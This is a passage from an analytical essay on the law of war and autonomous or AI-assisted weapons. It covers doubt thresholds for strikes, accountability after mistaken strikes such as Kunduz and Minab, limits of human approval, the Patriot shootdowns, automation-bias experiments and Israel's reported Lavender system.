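value of the military effect × chance of achieving it > value of the mistaken harm × chance of causing it.

The chance that a strike achieves its intended effect depends on whether the attacker has identified the target correctly, whether the weapon destroys it, and whether destroying it produces that effect. The chance of mistaken harm depends on whether the attacker has misidentified the target and whether the weapon destroys it. Suppose the weapon is equally likely to destroy a launcher or a lorry, and that destroying a launcher always has the intended effect. If p is the chance that the vehicle is a launcher, and the benefit of destroying a launcher is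 r times the harm of destroying a lorry, the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm when r × p > 1 − p, or equivalently when p > 1/(1 + r).

If the two values are equal, she must be more than 50 per cent sure. If the launcher is worth three times as much, 25 per cent is enough. If it is worth a ninth as much, she needs 90 per cent. Schmitt and Schauss warn against using their formula as a calculator, since nobody can measure these values precisely. But the arithmetic shows that their approach, unlike Norway's standard, can allow an attack on a vehicle that is probably civilian.

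This matters in the earlier example of a district with 10 launchers and 1,000 civilian lorries. At the looser threshold, about 32 per cent of the vehicles the software flagged were launchers. Attacking a flagged vehicle would fail Norway's test, but it could pass the formula if the value of destroying a launcher were a little more than twice the harm of hitting a lorry. At the stricter threshold, 80 per cent of the flagged vehicles were launchers, which would meet Norway's test but perhaps not France's or Spain's.

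Other lawyers have proposed sliding scales that protect civilians differently. Geoffrey Corn, borrowing from American law on police searches, would require only reasonable suspicion for enemy soldiers and military equipment, more evidence for objects that civilians normally use, and more still for civilians who may be taking part in the fighting. This is hard to apply to the launcher, because the attacker must know whether it is military equipment or a civilian lorry before she knows how much evidence she needs. Adil Haque would always require at least a reasonable belief that the target is lawful, and his scale quickly becomes stricter as the target's value falls. He argues that killing an innocent person by mistake is worse than mistakenly sparing someone who may go on to kill.

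Haque's minimum seems the better safeguard for a weapon that makes many decisions. The Schmitt and Schauss approach rules out attacks based on speculation, but beyond that it can allow a great deal of doubt if the target is valuable enough. A soldier applies that reasoning to one vehicle at a time, while a commander who builds it into a drone's threshold applies it to every vehicle the drone encounters, and on a busy road most of the vehicles hit could be civilian.

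A threshold fixed before launch also fits poorly with a standard that depends on circumstances. A launcher may be about to fire on a town at 02:10 and have no rockets left at 02:50. A person who knew this might accept more doubt at 02:10. A drone with one threshold applies it at both times, so a careful commander would set it for the least valuable launcher she was willing to attack.

Sari argues that programmers can apply the presumption of civilian status by making the weapon hold its fire when its confidence score is too low. But setting the threshold at 0.9 would not necessarily provide the 90 per cent certainty a lawyer might ask for, because the score is not the probability that the vehicle is a launcher.

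### Which argument fits which target

The two sides disagree little about a cruise missile fired at a building. The preselection view is right that people can finish verifying the target and assessing proportionality before launch, provided that someone checks the target again shortly before the missile is fired. They may still miss people inside the building.

A soldier with a Javelin can also verify a moving vehicle before he fires, but he may have to do it in seconds. The British manual applies the duty to verify even to a single soldier who opens fire on his own initiative. Locking on establishes the target's identity more reliably than it establishes proportionality, since the surroundings can change during the missile's flight. The Geneva experts' exclusion for weapons aimed at a specific target is consistent with Sari's analysis, since in both cases a person has determined what the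 weapon will attack.

When a Harpy is used against a stationary radar, the ICRC's approach can work for verifying the target's identity if staff know that nothing civilian in the area transmits a similar signal. Any radar the weapon finds will then be a lawful kind of target. In a desert, staff may also be able to establish that there is nobody to harm. Sari is right that in a city they could not finish the proportionality assessment before launch. His three options would not help much, because they all need a sensor that can detect people, which the Harpy's radar-seeking receiver cannot do.

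If reports of its autonomy are correct, the V2U is the hardest case, because both the identity of the vehicle and its surroundings are still unknown at launch. Sari better explains why verification is unfinished at that point, but the drone or a person must still complete it for the strike to be lawful. On a road with civilian traffic, a commander who has a working link and an operator able to catch the software's mistakes should use them. If the link fails, she needs evidence that the drone can recognise a launcher in that traffic and detect the people around it. Neither Russia nor the analysts who have described the V2U have published such evidence. For now, the ICRC's practical conclusion that such a weapon should be kept away from civilians is therefore sound, even if one rejects its claim that machines may never make legal judgements.

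## Who answers for a wrong strike

People chose the targets in Belgrade, Kunduz, Kabul and Minab, and none of those strikes has led to a criminal trial. Supporters of preselection nevertheless say that it leaves somebody to answer for a mistake.

Answering for a strike can mean going to prison, losing a command or paying compensation. The law sets a different test for each, so a strike may lead to one of these consequences without the others.

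### Five forms of responsibility

| Form | Who bears it | What someone has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal guilt | An individual | She meant to attack civilians or, on some readings of the law, knowingly ran the risk |
| Command responsibility | A commander | Her forces committed a crime that she knew or should have known about, and she failed to prevent or punish it |
| Military discipline | A member of the armed forces | She had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and neglected it |
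| State responsibility | A government | Its forces or agents broke an international rule |
| Maker's liability | A company | A defect in its product, or a failure to warn, caused the harm, and no immunity applies |

Criminal guilt is the hardest to prove. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians or civilian objects. According to Just Security, this excludes even gross negligence, so a planner who sincerely took the Minab school for a naval building would not be guilty. Additional Protocol I uses "wilfully" instead. In 2003, judges at the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal held in the case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić that this covers recklessness. Under that interpretation, a planner who went ahead knowing the file might well be wrong could be guilty.

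Command responsibility does not fully solve this problem because it depends on a crime by a subordinate. If everyone below the commander made an honest mistake, she has no crime to answer for. Under the Rome Statute, a military commander can be liable if she should have known of the violation. According to Just Security, she must have known of it or consciously disregarded clear information about it, but the Statute reserves that test for civilian superiors. A drone cannot commit a crime, so the doctrine does not make its commander liable for its mistakes as if it were a soldier. Alessandra Spadaro discusses this problem in *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (2023).

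Under Article 92 of the American military code, a court-martial can convict a service member of dereliction of duty for negligence alone. According to Just Security, this is the most realistic charge for the Minab strike because prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone meant to hit a school. They would still need to show that a particular service member neglected a duty.

Under the law of state responsibility, a government that breaks the rules owes reparation even if nobody can say which officer was at fault. But the government may deny carrying out the strike. The United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran blamed the United States for a strike around a sports centre in the city of Lamerd that killed or injured 22 civilians. According to The Straits Times, US Central Command says its forces launched no strikes into Lamerd that day. Victims also have few courts to go to, since the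 International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both governments have accepted its jurisdiction.

Weapons makers have strong protection in American courts. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for an attacking fighter, killing 290 people. Relatives sued the United States and the makers of the ship's Aegis combat system. An appeals court dismissed the case in 1992, holding that the law barred claims arising from combat, including those against the makers. In 1996 the American government agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting legal liability.

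### Belgrade, Kunduz and Kabul

After the Belgrade bombing, the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. The United States paid $4.5 million to the wounded and the families of the dead, and $28 million for the embassy building. In 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslav tribunal recommended that she not investigate. It reasoned that others had given the aircrew the wrong target, and that another agency had given senior leaders wrong information. Both points are fair, but together they place the blame on an agency whose officers the tribunal never examined.

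The Kunduz attack led to the most discipline. Central Command's investigation found that some personnel had broken both the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but it did not find a war crime, because nobody had known the building was a hospital. The Pentagon disciplined 16 people, including a general, with measures such as reprimands, retraining and removal from command. None faced a court-martial. Families received about $6,000 for each person killed, and the Pentagon set aside $5.7 million to help build a new hospital.

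The Air Force's inspector general found no violation of law in the Kabul drone strike, and in December 2021 Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted his commanders' recommendation not to punish anyone. The government offered the victims' family condolence payments and help moving to the United States.

| Strike | How people chose the target | Known action against individuals | Criminal charges |
|---|---|---|---|
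| Belgrade, 1999 | Planned, from a file | One dismissed, six reprimanded | None |
| Kunduz, 2015 | During the mission, by eye | 16 disciplined | None |
| Kabul, 2021 | During the mission, from video | None | None |
| Minab, 2026 | Planned, from a file | None announced | None |

The strike on a building that a crew picked out by eye led to more discipline than either of the strikes on buildings that planners took from a file. Four cases are too few to explain the pattern, and other differences could account for it. In the Kunduz case, investigators could point to people who had broken specific rules, while in the Belgrade case one officer had used the wrong technique to find the address. The victims also differed in influence. China is a major power and Médecins Sans Frontières is a well-known charity, while the Ahmadi family had to rely on journalists to show who they were.

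### Minab

On 13 March 2026, Hegseth announced that a general from outside Central Command would lead a formal investigation. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* quotes his promise to share the truth once investigators had it. Officials later told Bloomberg, in the report carried by the Los Angeles Times, that some Pentagon personnel had known within hours that the United States was responsible.

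The investigation then slowed. Investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, but CNN reported in July that the military had delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik International, cites the same CNN reporting as saying that a final phase had not begun after months. Officials cited by Bloomberg said in September that the inquiry had been all but complete for some time. Both accounts could be true if the general had finished the main inquiry while the intelligence review was still pending.

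In its report of 17 September, the UN mission described the attack as indiscriminate and found reasonable grounds to call it a war crime. It said the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target and had been "aware of a substantial risk" of hitting a civilian object.

That finding uses the broader, recklessness-based reading of a war crime, while Just Security applied the Rome Statute's narrower one. It also attributes awareness to a whole country, whereas a criminal court would have to find that a particular person was aware. The analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 was probably not the officer who produced the coordinates in 2026. The mission's findings are not binding, as Gulf News notes, and neither the United States nor Iran has joined the International Criminal Court. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction over crimes on Iranian soil, but that would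 also expose Iranian officials to prosecution, and the same UN report accuses Iran's authorities of crimes against humanity.

In October, Hegseth's advisers told Pentagon staff that they planned to hold the American report until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times. More than 70 Democratic lawmakers had just written to Hegseth about an apparent lack of accountability for civilian deaths in Iran. When a reporter asked him on 20 October what he had to say to the families, he replied that the Pentagon would release the investigation "when it's time" (Rupar, 2026).

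The elections passed without a release. The defence bill that could force one was still in final negotiations in early December, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*. The Pentagon has announced no punishments or compensation.

Earlier administrations admitted such strikes faster. TRT Haber's *ABD, İran'da okulun vurulmasına yönelik sessizliğini koruyor* contrasts the silence over Minab with the admissions made within days of the Kunduz strike and three weeks after the Kabul strike. Charles Blaha, a former State Department official, suggested that officials might be reluctant to contradict President Trump, who had blamed Iran. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the administration also fired inspectors general, the officials who would normally investigate failures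 inside government departments. An inspector general reviewed the Kabul strike.

Congress can also hold a defence secretary responsible through impeachment, which does not require a crime in the ordinary sense. Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, introduced eight articles against Hegseth in November. One accused him of dismantling the safeguards against civilian harm that Congress had required, and Tehran Times' *Massie forces House vote to impeach Hegseth over Iran war* links that charge to the school. The House voted 211 to 204 to send the resolution to a committee, which effectively killed it, according to CBS News' *House blocks Massie's effort to impeach Hegseth, voting to kill resolution*. Hegseth called the effort a farce. Since the articles also covered the Caribbean, Venezuela and Yemen, the vote is weak evidence of what members thought of Minab.

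### A full file and nobody to blame

The Minab strike probably left a long paper trail: a numbered database entry, an analyst's remarks, a record in Maven and an approved target list. But the officials Bloomberg cited described an accumulation of small decisions rather than a single catastrophic one. Nearly everyone involved could offer an investigator a defence. Palantir has given the defence attributed to it below, and the others are guesses.

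| Part in the strike | Likely defence |
|---|---|
| Agency responsible for the database entry | Planners must check old data against new images before a strike |
| Analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 | The remarks were on file, in a system that nobody had connected to the database |
| Officers who made the coordinates | The database listed the building as military, and the deadline was short |
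| Military lawyer | The file described a lawful target |
| Palantir | The company is not responsible for the underlying data |
| Commander who approved the list | Specialists had already vetted more than 1,000 targets |
| Ship's crew | They fired at the coordinates they received |

The ship's crew had no way to know about the school. An officer who produced the coordinates might be guilty of dereliction if checking the old data was clearly her job. If a whole team shared that job, each member could say she thought a colleague had done it. Just Security argues that a legal review based on stale data would not have exposed the error, and calls the failure systemic. Article 92 does not apply to a civilian analyst, but her agency could dismiss her, as the CIA did after Belgrade.

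Palantir has a strong contractual defence. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts told Bloomberg that the government keeps primary responsibility for the quality of the data. They added that users often come to expect things from such software that the contract does not promise. Former senior officers work for Palantir inside Central Command's headquarters, keeping the software running. If any of them knew that staff expected Maven to catch old intelligence, the company had a chance to correct that expectation. Its later decision to add checks for old intelligence would be weak evidence of fault in an American court, because judges usually exclude later repairs as proof of negligence so that companies are not afraid to make them.

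Adding reviewers can make the problem worse. Suppose one analyst, who knows that nobody else will look, catches half of all outdated entries. If six people review each entry instead, and each trusts the other five and catches only one in ten, the chance that all six miss an outdated entry is 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the analyst working alone. All six would have signed the file, and a disciplinary board would struggle to say that any one of them had behaved much worse than the rest.

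### The responsibility gap

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the best-known argument that machine-selected strikes are different. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered, and asks who could fairly be blamed. The programmers may have warned that the machine would sometimes attack the wrong people, and a machine that learns will do things they could not have predicted. The commander gave the order, but if the aircraft really makes its own choices, her order did not determine what it did. Nobody can meaningfully punish the machine, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow thinks a just war requires that someone can fairly be held responsible for such deaths, so he concludes that using these weapons would be wrong.

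Sparrow's argument depends on a machine that makes choices in a fairly rich sense. A drone that compares lorries with a stored profile is closer to an ordinary weapon with an error rate, and Sparrow accepts that officers can bear responsibility for the risk that ordinary weapons go astray. The responsibility gap he describes may arise later, with weapons that reason about their orders. For a Harpy or a V2U, the practical difficulty is finding out what each person involved knew.

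Suppose the drone hunting the launcher destroys a lorry loaded with steel pipes. The developer's engineers may have known that their software confuses pipes with rocket tubes, but not that pipe lorries use this road. The commander's staff may have known about the lorries but not about this flaw in the software. Neither group had both facts, so neither knowingly sent the drone to destroy a pipe lorry. Knowledge was divided in much the same way at Minab.

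American courts have sometimes combined knowledge that was divided among several people. In a 1987 case against the Bank of New England, an appeals court let a jury add together what different employees knew, but this made the bank guilty, not any individual employee. State responsibility can work in a similar way, so it is the most natural form of responsibility for both the pipe lorry and the school.

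In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo (2025) lists further obstacles to criminal cases. A court would first have to decide whether an attack caused by a software failure counts as the commander's act, then trace the cause through code that even its makers may not understand. Bo expects prosecutors to turn to failures to supervise, since people will increasingly watch machines instead of directing them. Programmers might also face charges, as might the officials who carry out Additional Protocol I's mandatory legal review of new weapons. As of 2025, nobody had brought a prosecution over an AI-enabled strike.

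### Whether a known error rate is reckless

A person is reckless if she consciously takes a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Testing a weapon may produce a written record of that risk. The earlier search, with 40 civilian lorries and an error rate of one in 200, had about an 18 per cent chance of hitting at least one lorry. Over ten such missions, the chance is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. After a hundred, the commander should expect to have hit about 20 lorries.

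She can therefore say before each mission that it will probably harm nobody, even though her headquarters can be almost certain that the campaign will harm someone. The Rome Statute treats a person as intending a consequence if they know it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Read literally, this rule could make a long campaign criminal even if every mission was defensible. That conclusion seems too strong, because every air force knows that some of its bombs will miss, and the law does not treat each miss as deliberate.

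Much depends on whether the risk was justifiable. A rate of one in 200 might be acceptable on a road under curfew, where the launcher is about to fire on a town and no operator can see it. The same rate would be hard to defend if an operator with a working link could have looked at the lorry first. The case for recklessness is clearer if the commander sent the drone down a road full of pipe lorries after her staff had told her that the software flags half of all such lorries. Investigators would need to know which test results she had read and whether they covered roads like this one.

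Strikes on fixed targets can carry the same risk. A headquarters that strikes 1,000 sites from a list last checked seven years ago can predict that some entries are wrong, even though each one looks sound. In one respect its position is worse than the drone commander's, because she cannot know which lorry the software will misidentify, while the headquarters could find most of its bad entries by looking at new photographs. If easy precautions make a risk harder to excuse, launching from an old list may be more reckless than launching a drone with a small, well-measured error rate.

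A rule that punished commanders only for risks they knew about would reward ignorance, because a commander could avoid punishment by never asking for test results. Armed forces can prevent this by making testing a duty. Anyone who fields an untested weapon is then derelict, regardless of what they knew about its risks.

### Heller and Bo on unpunished mistakes

Heller accepts that nobody may be criminally responsible when an autonomous weapon hits the wrong object, but he doubts that this problem is unique to autonomous weapons. A soldier who honestly mistakes a civilian vehicle for an enemy tank commits no war crime, and neither does an operator whose normally reliable missile malfunctions, unless she suspected that it might. Heller thinks the gap in criminal responsibility matters only if autonomous weapons widen it. If, for example, human crews wrongly hit four civilian vehicles in every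 100 strikes and autonomous drones hit two, and nobody goes to prison in either case, the drones cause fewer unpunished deaths.

Bo agrees that war already has an accountability gap, but does not accept that it is inevitable. She blames it partly on laws written mainly for intended harm and on a lack of political will, both of which governments could change. She also rejects the comparison between human and machine error, because armed forces are putting people and software into the same process, where the mistakes of one cause mistakes by the other. A planner who trusts a wrong recommendation has made a human error, but the software helped to cause it, and people chose the data that trained the software. No one has good figures for human error to compare with the machine's. Governments have not agreed on what error rate would be acceptable, or even on whether a weapon that is wrong half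 the time is unlawful in itself.

Heller is right about the record. The aftermaths of Kunduz, Kabul and Minab fit his description of human war better than they fit the claim that human choice guarantees accountability. Bo's refusal to accept the accountability gap does not refute him, since he could regret the gap too and still deny that it is a reason to ban one kind of weapon. Her doubts about the comparison are a stronger objection, but they also weaken her own side's case. Without the missing figures, Heller cannot show that the gap would shrink, and her side cannot show that it would grow.

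Heller's test leaves out punishments short of prison. Sixteen people faced discipline after Kunduz because investigators could reconstruct what each had done. Investigators can also ask whether a soldier's mistake was honest, and sometimes it was not. If a drone selected the lorry, they have to question the people who tested and launched it instead, and they won't get answers if those people kept no records. Bo also warns of the opposite danger. As automation took over more of the flying in aviation, investigators went on blaming the pilots. An army could likewise satisfy the public by punishing whichever operator sat nearest the screen.

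### Payment without fault

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, proposes that states should pay for civilian harm in war whether or not they broke the law. She calls such harms "war torts", after the branch of law that makes people pay for injuries they cause. Her 2016 proposal covered only autonomous weapons, while her 2022 version covers war in general. The change is a clear improvement, because under the 2016 version the families in Minab would get nothing on the ground that a person had picked the building.

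States have accepted similar liability in peacetime. Under a 1972 treaty, a country pays for damage its space objects cause on the ground, even if no one proves it was at fault. When a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars and the Soviet Union eventually paid 3 million.

Large enough payments for deaths could also affect how commanders set their weapons. In the example with 40 lorries, each mission destroys 0.2 civilian lorries on average, or 0.04 at a stricter threshold where the weapon misidentifies one lorry in 1,000. If each lorry has one driver and each death costs $1 million, the stricter setting saves $160,000 a mission. At the Kunduz rate of $6,000 a death, it saves $960, which is too little to influence the choice of setting.

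The main objection is that a rich country could treat the payments as a fee for killing civilians. Crootof would keep war crimes trials alongside them, which partly addresses this, though such trials are rare. A country defending itself against invasion might also owe large sums for lawful strikes, and its enemies could invent victims. Governments would have to agree on a body to judge claims, and none has shown much interest in submitting to one. Even so, this is the only proposal that would help a victim's family when nobody can work out how the mistake happened.

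### Records and named people

Records can settle disputes about a strike when people's memories are unreliable. The crew of the Vincennes remembered the airliner descending towards them, but the ship's Aegis data tapes showed it climbing.

For an attack drone, the most dependable records are made before launch. The unit can keep a copy of the software, the target profile, the threshold, the search limits and the name of whoever approved them. If the drone can also send back the last image it matched, investigators can run that image through the same software to see whether it repeats an error, such as identifying a lorry as a launcher. They cannot replay a tired operator's decision in this way. Jamming may block the image, so a commander who expects it could send a second drone to watch. Investigators of the fatal strike in Zaporizhzhia had to rely on wreckage and a computer that the Russians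 had failed to encrypt.

A record is of little use to the public if the government that made it decides who may read it. The Minab inquiry probably has most of the records it needs, so a legal deadline for publishing its report would improve accountability more than another log would. The House's draft defence bill includes a deadline, but it would send the report only to a committee, and the deadline period would begin only when the Pentagon declared the report complete.

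Naming a responsible person would address the problem of the six signatures. At present an agency is responsible for each entry on the strike list, and an agency cannot be court-martialed. For a building, one officer would instead sign to say when she last checked its use and what evidence she relied on, and an entry without a recent signature would drop off the list. Dereliction requires a duty that the person knew about or should have known about. The signature would be evidence of that knowledge, which a prosecutor in the Minab case may lack.

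For a weapon that finds its own targets, two people would have to sign. An engineer or test officer would state which vehicles the profile confuses, and in what conditions. The commander would state that she had read this and that the search area matched those conditions. She would therefore have the facts about both the software and the road before launch. Junior staff could become scapegoats if they signed for thousands of entries they had no time to check, so whoever signs needs enough time to check the entries and the authority to stop a strike.

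### What would show a difference

Nobody can yet say whether sensor-identified strikes lead to less accountability, because there are almost no confirmed cases to compare. Researchers would need a list of mistaken strikes of both kinds, including those the press never reported. For each strike, they would record whether investigators found the cause, whether they could name someone who had neglected a duty, what happened to that person, and how long the victims waited for an admission or a payment. The strikes compared should be by the same armed force in the same period, because the difference between Kunduz and Minab may be due more to the government in office than to how people chose the targets.

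If one in five mistaken strikes on preselected targets led to discipline, compared with one in 20 on targets identified by sensors, researchers would need about 75 mistaken strikes of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

Exercises could give armed forces some evidence sooner. They could plant an outdated entry in a practice target list and a misleading vehicle in the path of a practice drone, then give the surviving records to investigators who did not know what had gone wrong. If the investigators could regularly trace the bad entry to a person but could not do the same for the drone's error, that would support the view that preselecting targets makes accountability easier. If they could trace both errors to a person equally often, the advantage would come from keeping good records, regardless of whether a person or a machine had picked the target.

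## Whether human approval catches errors

After a bad strike, investigators can question the officer who approved the target. But her approval can prevent such a strike only if she is able to see the error, which depends on when she reviews the target and what information she has. If she is watching live video, she may notice children, but she won't see that the target's database entry is eight years old. If she is approving a list of coordinates, she may be unable to see either.

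### Four points where a person can stop a strike

Armed forces can let someone refuse a target when an analyst enters it in the database, when reviewers validate it, when a crew releases the weapon, or while the weapon is in flight. The table shows what a careful person could usually detect at each point.

| Point and target | Wrong place | Wrong identity | Outdated function | Civilians undetected |
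|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database entry, fixed | Yes, with a map and a recent image | Yes, with a second source | Yes, but only as of that day | Regular patterns, such as school hours |
| Database entry, moving | No, it will move | Only the features to look for | Seldom | No |
| Validation, fixed | If reviewers see the sources | If reviewers see the sources | If they check the date and order a new image | Regular patterns |
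| Validation, moving | Only with live tracking | With current video | Sometimes | Only around its present position |
| Release, fixed | A typing error, if the crew compares figures | Seldom, without a camera | Seldom, without a camera | Only people in view of a camera |
| Release, moving | Yes, if it is in view | Sometimes | Sometimes, as when troops leave a bus | People in view |
| In flight, fixed | With video or a late warning | Sometimes, with video | With video or a late warning | Late arrivals in view |
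| In flight, moving | Whether the weapon is following the right object | Sometimes | Sometimes | Late arrivals in view |

The rows for moving targets apply when a person picked the object. If a drone finds the launcher by itself, a person can judge that launcher only during the flight.

Human review at any one point cannot catch all four errors. If a headquarters moves its only careful reviewer from the database to the launch, it is more likely to spot people at the target but less likely to notice an outdated target file.

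The reviewer also has to notice the error and act in time. Suppose the error is visible to her in 40 per cent of mistaken strikes, she notices half of those errors, and she can stop 80 per cent of the strikes where she notices one. She then prevents 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 16 per cent, of mistaken strikes. If she noticed every visible error, she would prevent 32 per cent. Even then, preventing the other 68 per cent would require better information or an earlier warning.

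### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-documented combat evidence comes from Patriot, the US Army's system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that American Patriot units made 11 engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nine were against ballistic missiles. The other two destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

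*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry, describes how a Patriot computer classified a Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes on radars. The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles from all over the world. The aircraft's identification equipment did not answer the battery's signal, most likely because its power supply had failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired.

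The inquiry found that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider view of the airspace that might have identified the Tornado as friendly. The crew decided to fire, but nearly everything they knew about the object came from the computer whose classification they were supposed to check.

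Commanders then put their launchers on standby so that somebody could take a second look before any shot. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, explains how that safeguard failed within days. Radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found no ballistic missile and homed in on the F/A-18.

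An operator can abort a Patriot missile in flight. An Army board wanted to reprimand the officer for not doing so, but Hawley calls this hindsight and doubts that the crew knew an aircraft was there. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that operators at two batteries and a command centre made the same mistake. All three groups probably had little information beyond what came from Patriot's own sensors.

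The Army was alarmed that two of the 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, involved friendly aircraft. With so few engagements, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 52 per cent. The figure also excludes the aircraft that crews correctly chose not to engage. These cases show how human approval can fail, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how often it fails.

Officials disagreed about the remedy. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, wanted Patriot to rely more on operators and less on full automation. Hawley also wanted soldiers to make the final decision, but he came to doubt that people can supervise such a system reliably, because almost nothing happens for hours and then they have a minute to understand what is happening. He considers an automated weapon with a badly trained crew fully automatic in practice. The Army later taught crews to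 question the system's classifications, and the Air Force kept authority over Patriot shots. As of 2017, similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events didn't follow the script.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice more than its accuracy justifies. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject good advice because a machine gave it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, treats Patriot as a case of bias arising from an organisation's policies and procedures. Experiments can show whether the bias also appears in people who haven't been trained in those policies and procedures.

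The largest of these experiments, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own forces or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received advice, attributed to an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

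A little knowledge of AI seems to make people more likely to defer to its advice. When the advice came from an AI, people who knew least about AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer, compared with 25 per cent for people with a little more background and 16 per cent for those with the most.

Changing an answer is not always a mistake, though. Participants had averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, and guessing would give 2.5 on average. People who can barely tell the aircraft apart have good reason to listen to an adviser described, in some cases, as having "undergone extensive testing".

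*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports results from the same test, given in May 2025 to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. It compares them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. On the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and the others in 9.0 per cent. The advice was wrong in only about half of the trials in these rounds. When it was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and the others about 18 per cent, after adjustment for differences between the groups.

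The study also concludes that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make distrust a bigger problem than deference. That figure may be much too high. According to the paper, it covers only trials in which the advice contradicted a participant's first answer, and there were 516 of these for the cadets. But 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, four-ninths of them with AI advice, would give only about 524 trials with any advice, contradictory or not. The count therefore seems to include people whose first answer was already right and who were recorded as rejecting good advice because they didn't change it.

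The cadets' lower rate of following wrong advice is encouraging, but they were volunteers looking at drawings, with no lives at stake, and the comparison group had taken the test three years earlier. The experiment also could not measure what happens when people take the absence of a software warning as reassurance, a mistake some Central Command staff reportedly made when they expected Maven to flag old intelligence.

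Kahn and colleagues also cite a review of earlier research which found that people miss more machine errors when the machine is consistently accurate. More accurate software can still make strikes safer, even if the operator catches a smaller share of its errors. If the software is wrong about one lorry in 200 and the operator catches half the mistakes, about one lorry in 400 is subject to an uncaught error. If the software is wrong about one in 1,000 and she catches only a tenth of the mistakes, the figure falls to about one in 1,100.

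### Lavender and the men tracked to their homes

During its war in Gaza, Israel used software called Lavender that scored people on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. The fullest account is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), which relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people at its peak. About two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of its selections by hand and judged 90 per cent of them correct. After that, the officers said, the army let them adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name.

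One senior officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, only to confirm that it was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. In a hypothetical example, Lavender marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and 30 of those 100 are women. The check removes the 30 women and leaves 70 errors among 970 names, or about 7 per cent. Spending 20 minutes on the same check would leave the same 70 errors. To catch more errors, the reviewer needed to check something else, such as whether the man still had the phone that had made him look suspicious.

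The 90 per cent figure also applies only to the list as it stood when staff sampled it. The same officer said that when targets ran short, the army attacked people with lower scores, which would normally lead to more mistakes.

A man who moves around a city is hard to attack from the air because somebody has to find him and keep him in view. According to +972 Magazine, a second tool, called Where's Daddy?, alerted the military when a marked man entered his family home, and aircraft then bombed the house, usually at night. This let the military attack a moving target as a fixed one, with coordinates that planners could prepare in advance.

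This made aiming easier but did not confirm who was inside. A man might have given his phone to his son, or gone out again before the aircraft arrived. If Lavender were right about 90 per cent of men, and 90 per cent of those were still at home when the bomb fell, only 81 per cent of strikes would hit a house with the intended militant inside. Even a perfect check of the address by a reviewer would not raise that figure.

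It also moved the attack to the place where his family was most likely to be. Officers told the magazine that the army would accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill one junior militant. If so, the rules allowed many of those deaths, and an approver could not have caught them as errors.

The evidence for these claims varies in strength. Human Rights Watch (2024) confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool with the home-alert function, but confirmed no further technical details. It judged that phone locations alone are not accurate enough for such strikes. The 20-second figure comes from unnamed sources, whose testimony Fortune (2024) could not verify. The Israeli military told Fortune that its software only assists officers and that an analyst must independently examine every target. Based on later reporting by The Washington Post, Kahn and colleagues think the reports of reviews lasting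 seconds were probably wrong. They attribute the results to the levels of confidence that commanders chose to accept.

In the first weeks, some officers may have done less than written directives required. Records of how long each file was open would help show whether they did, but the Israeli military has published none.

### How long a reviewer has

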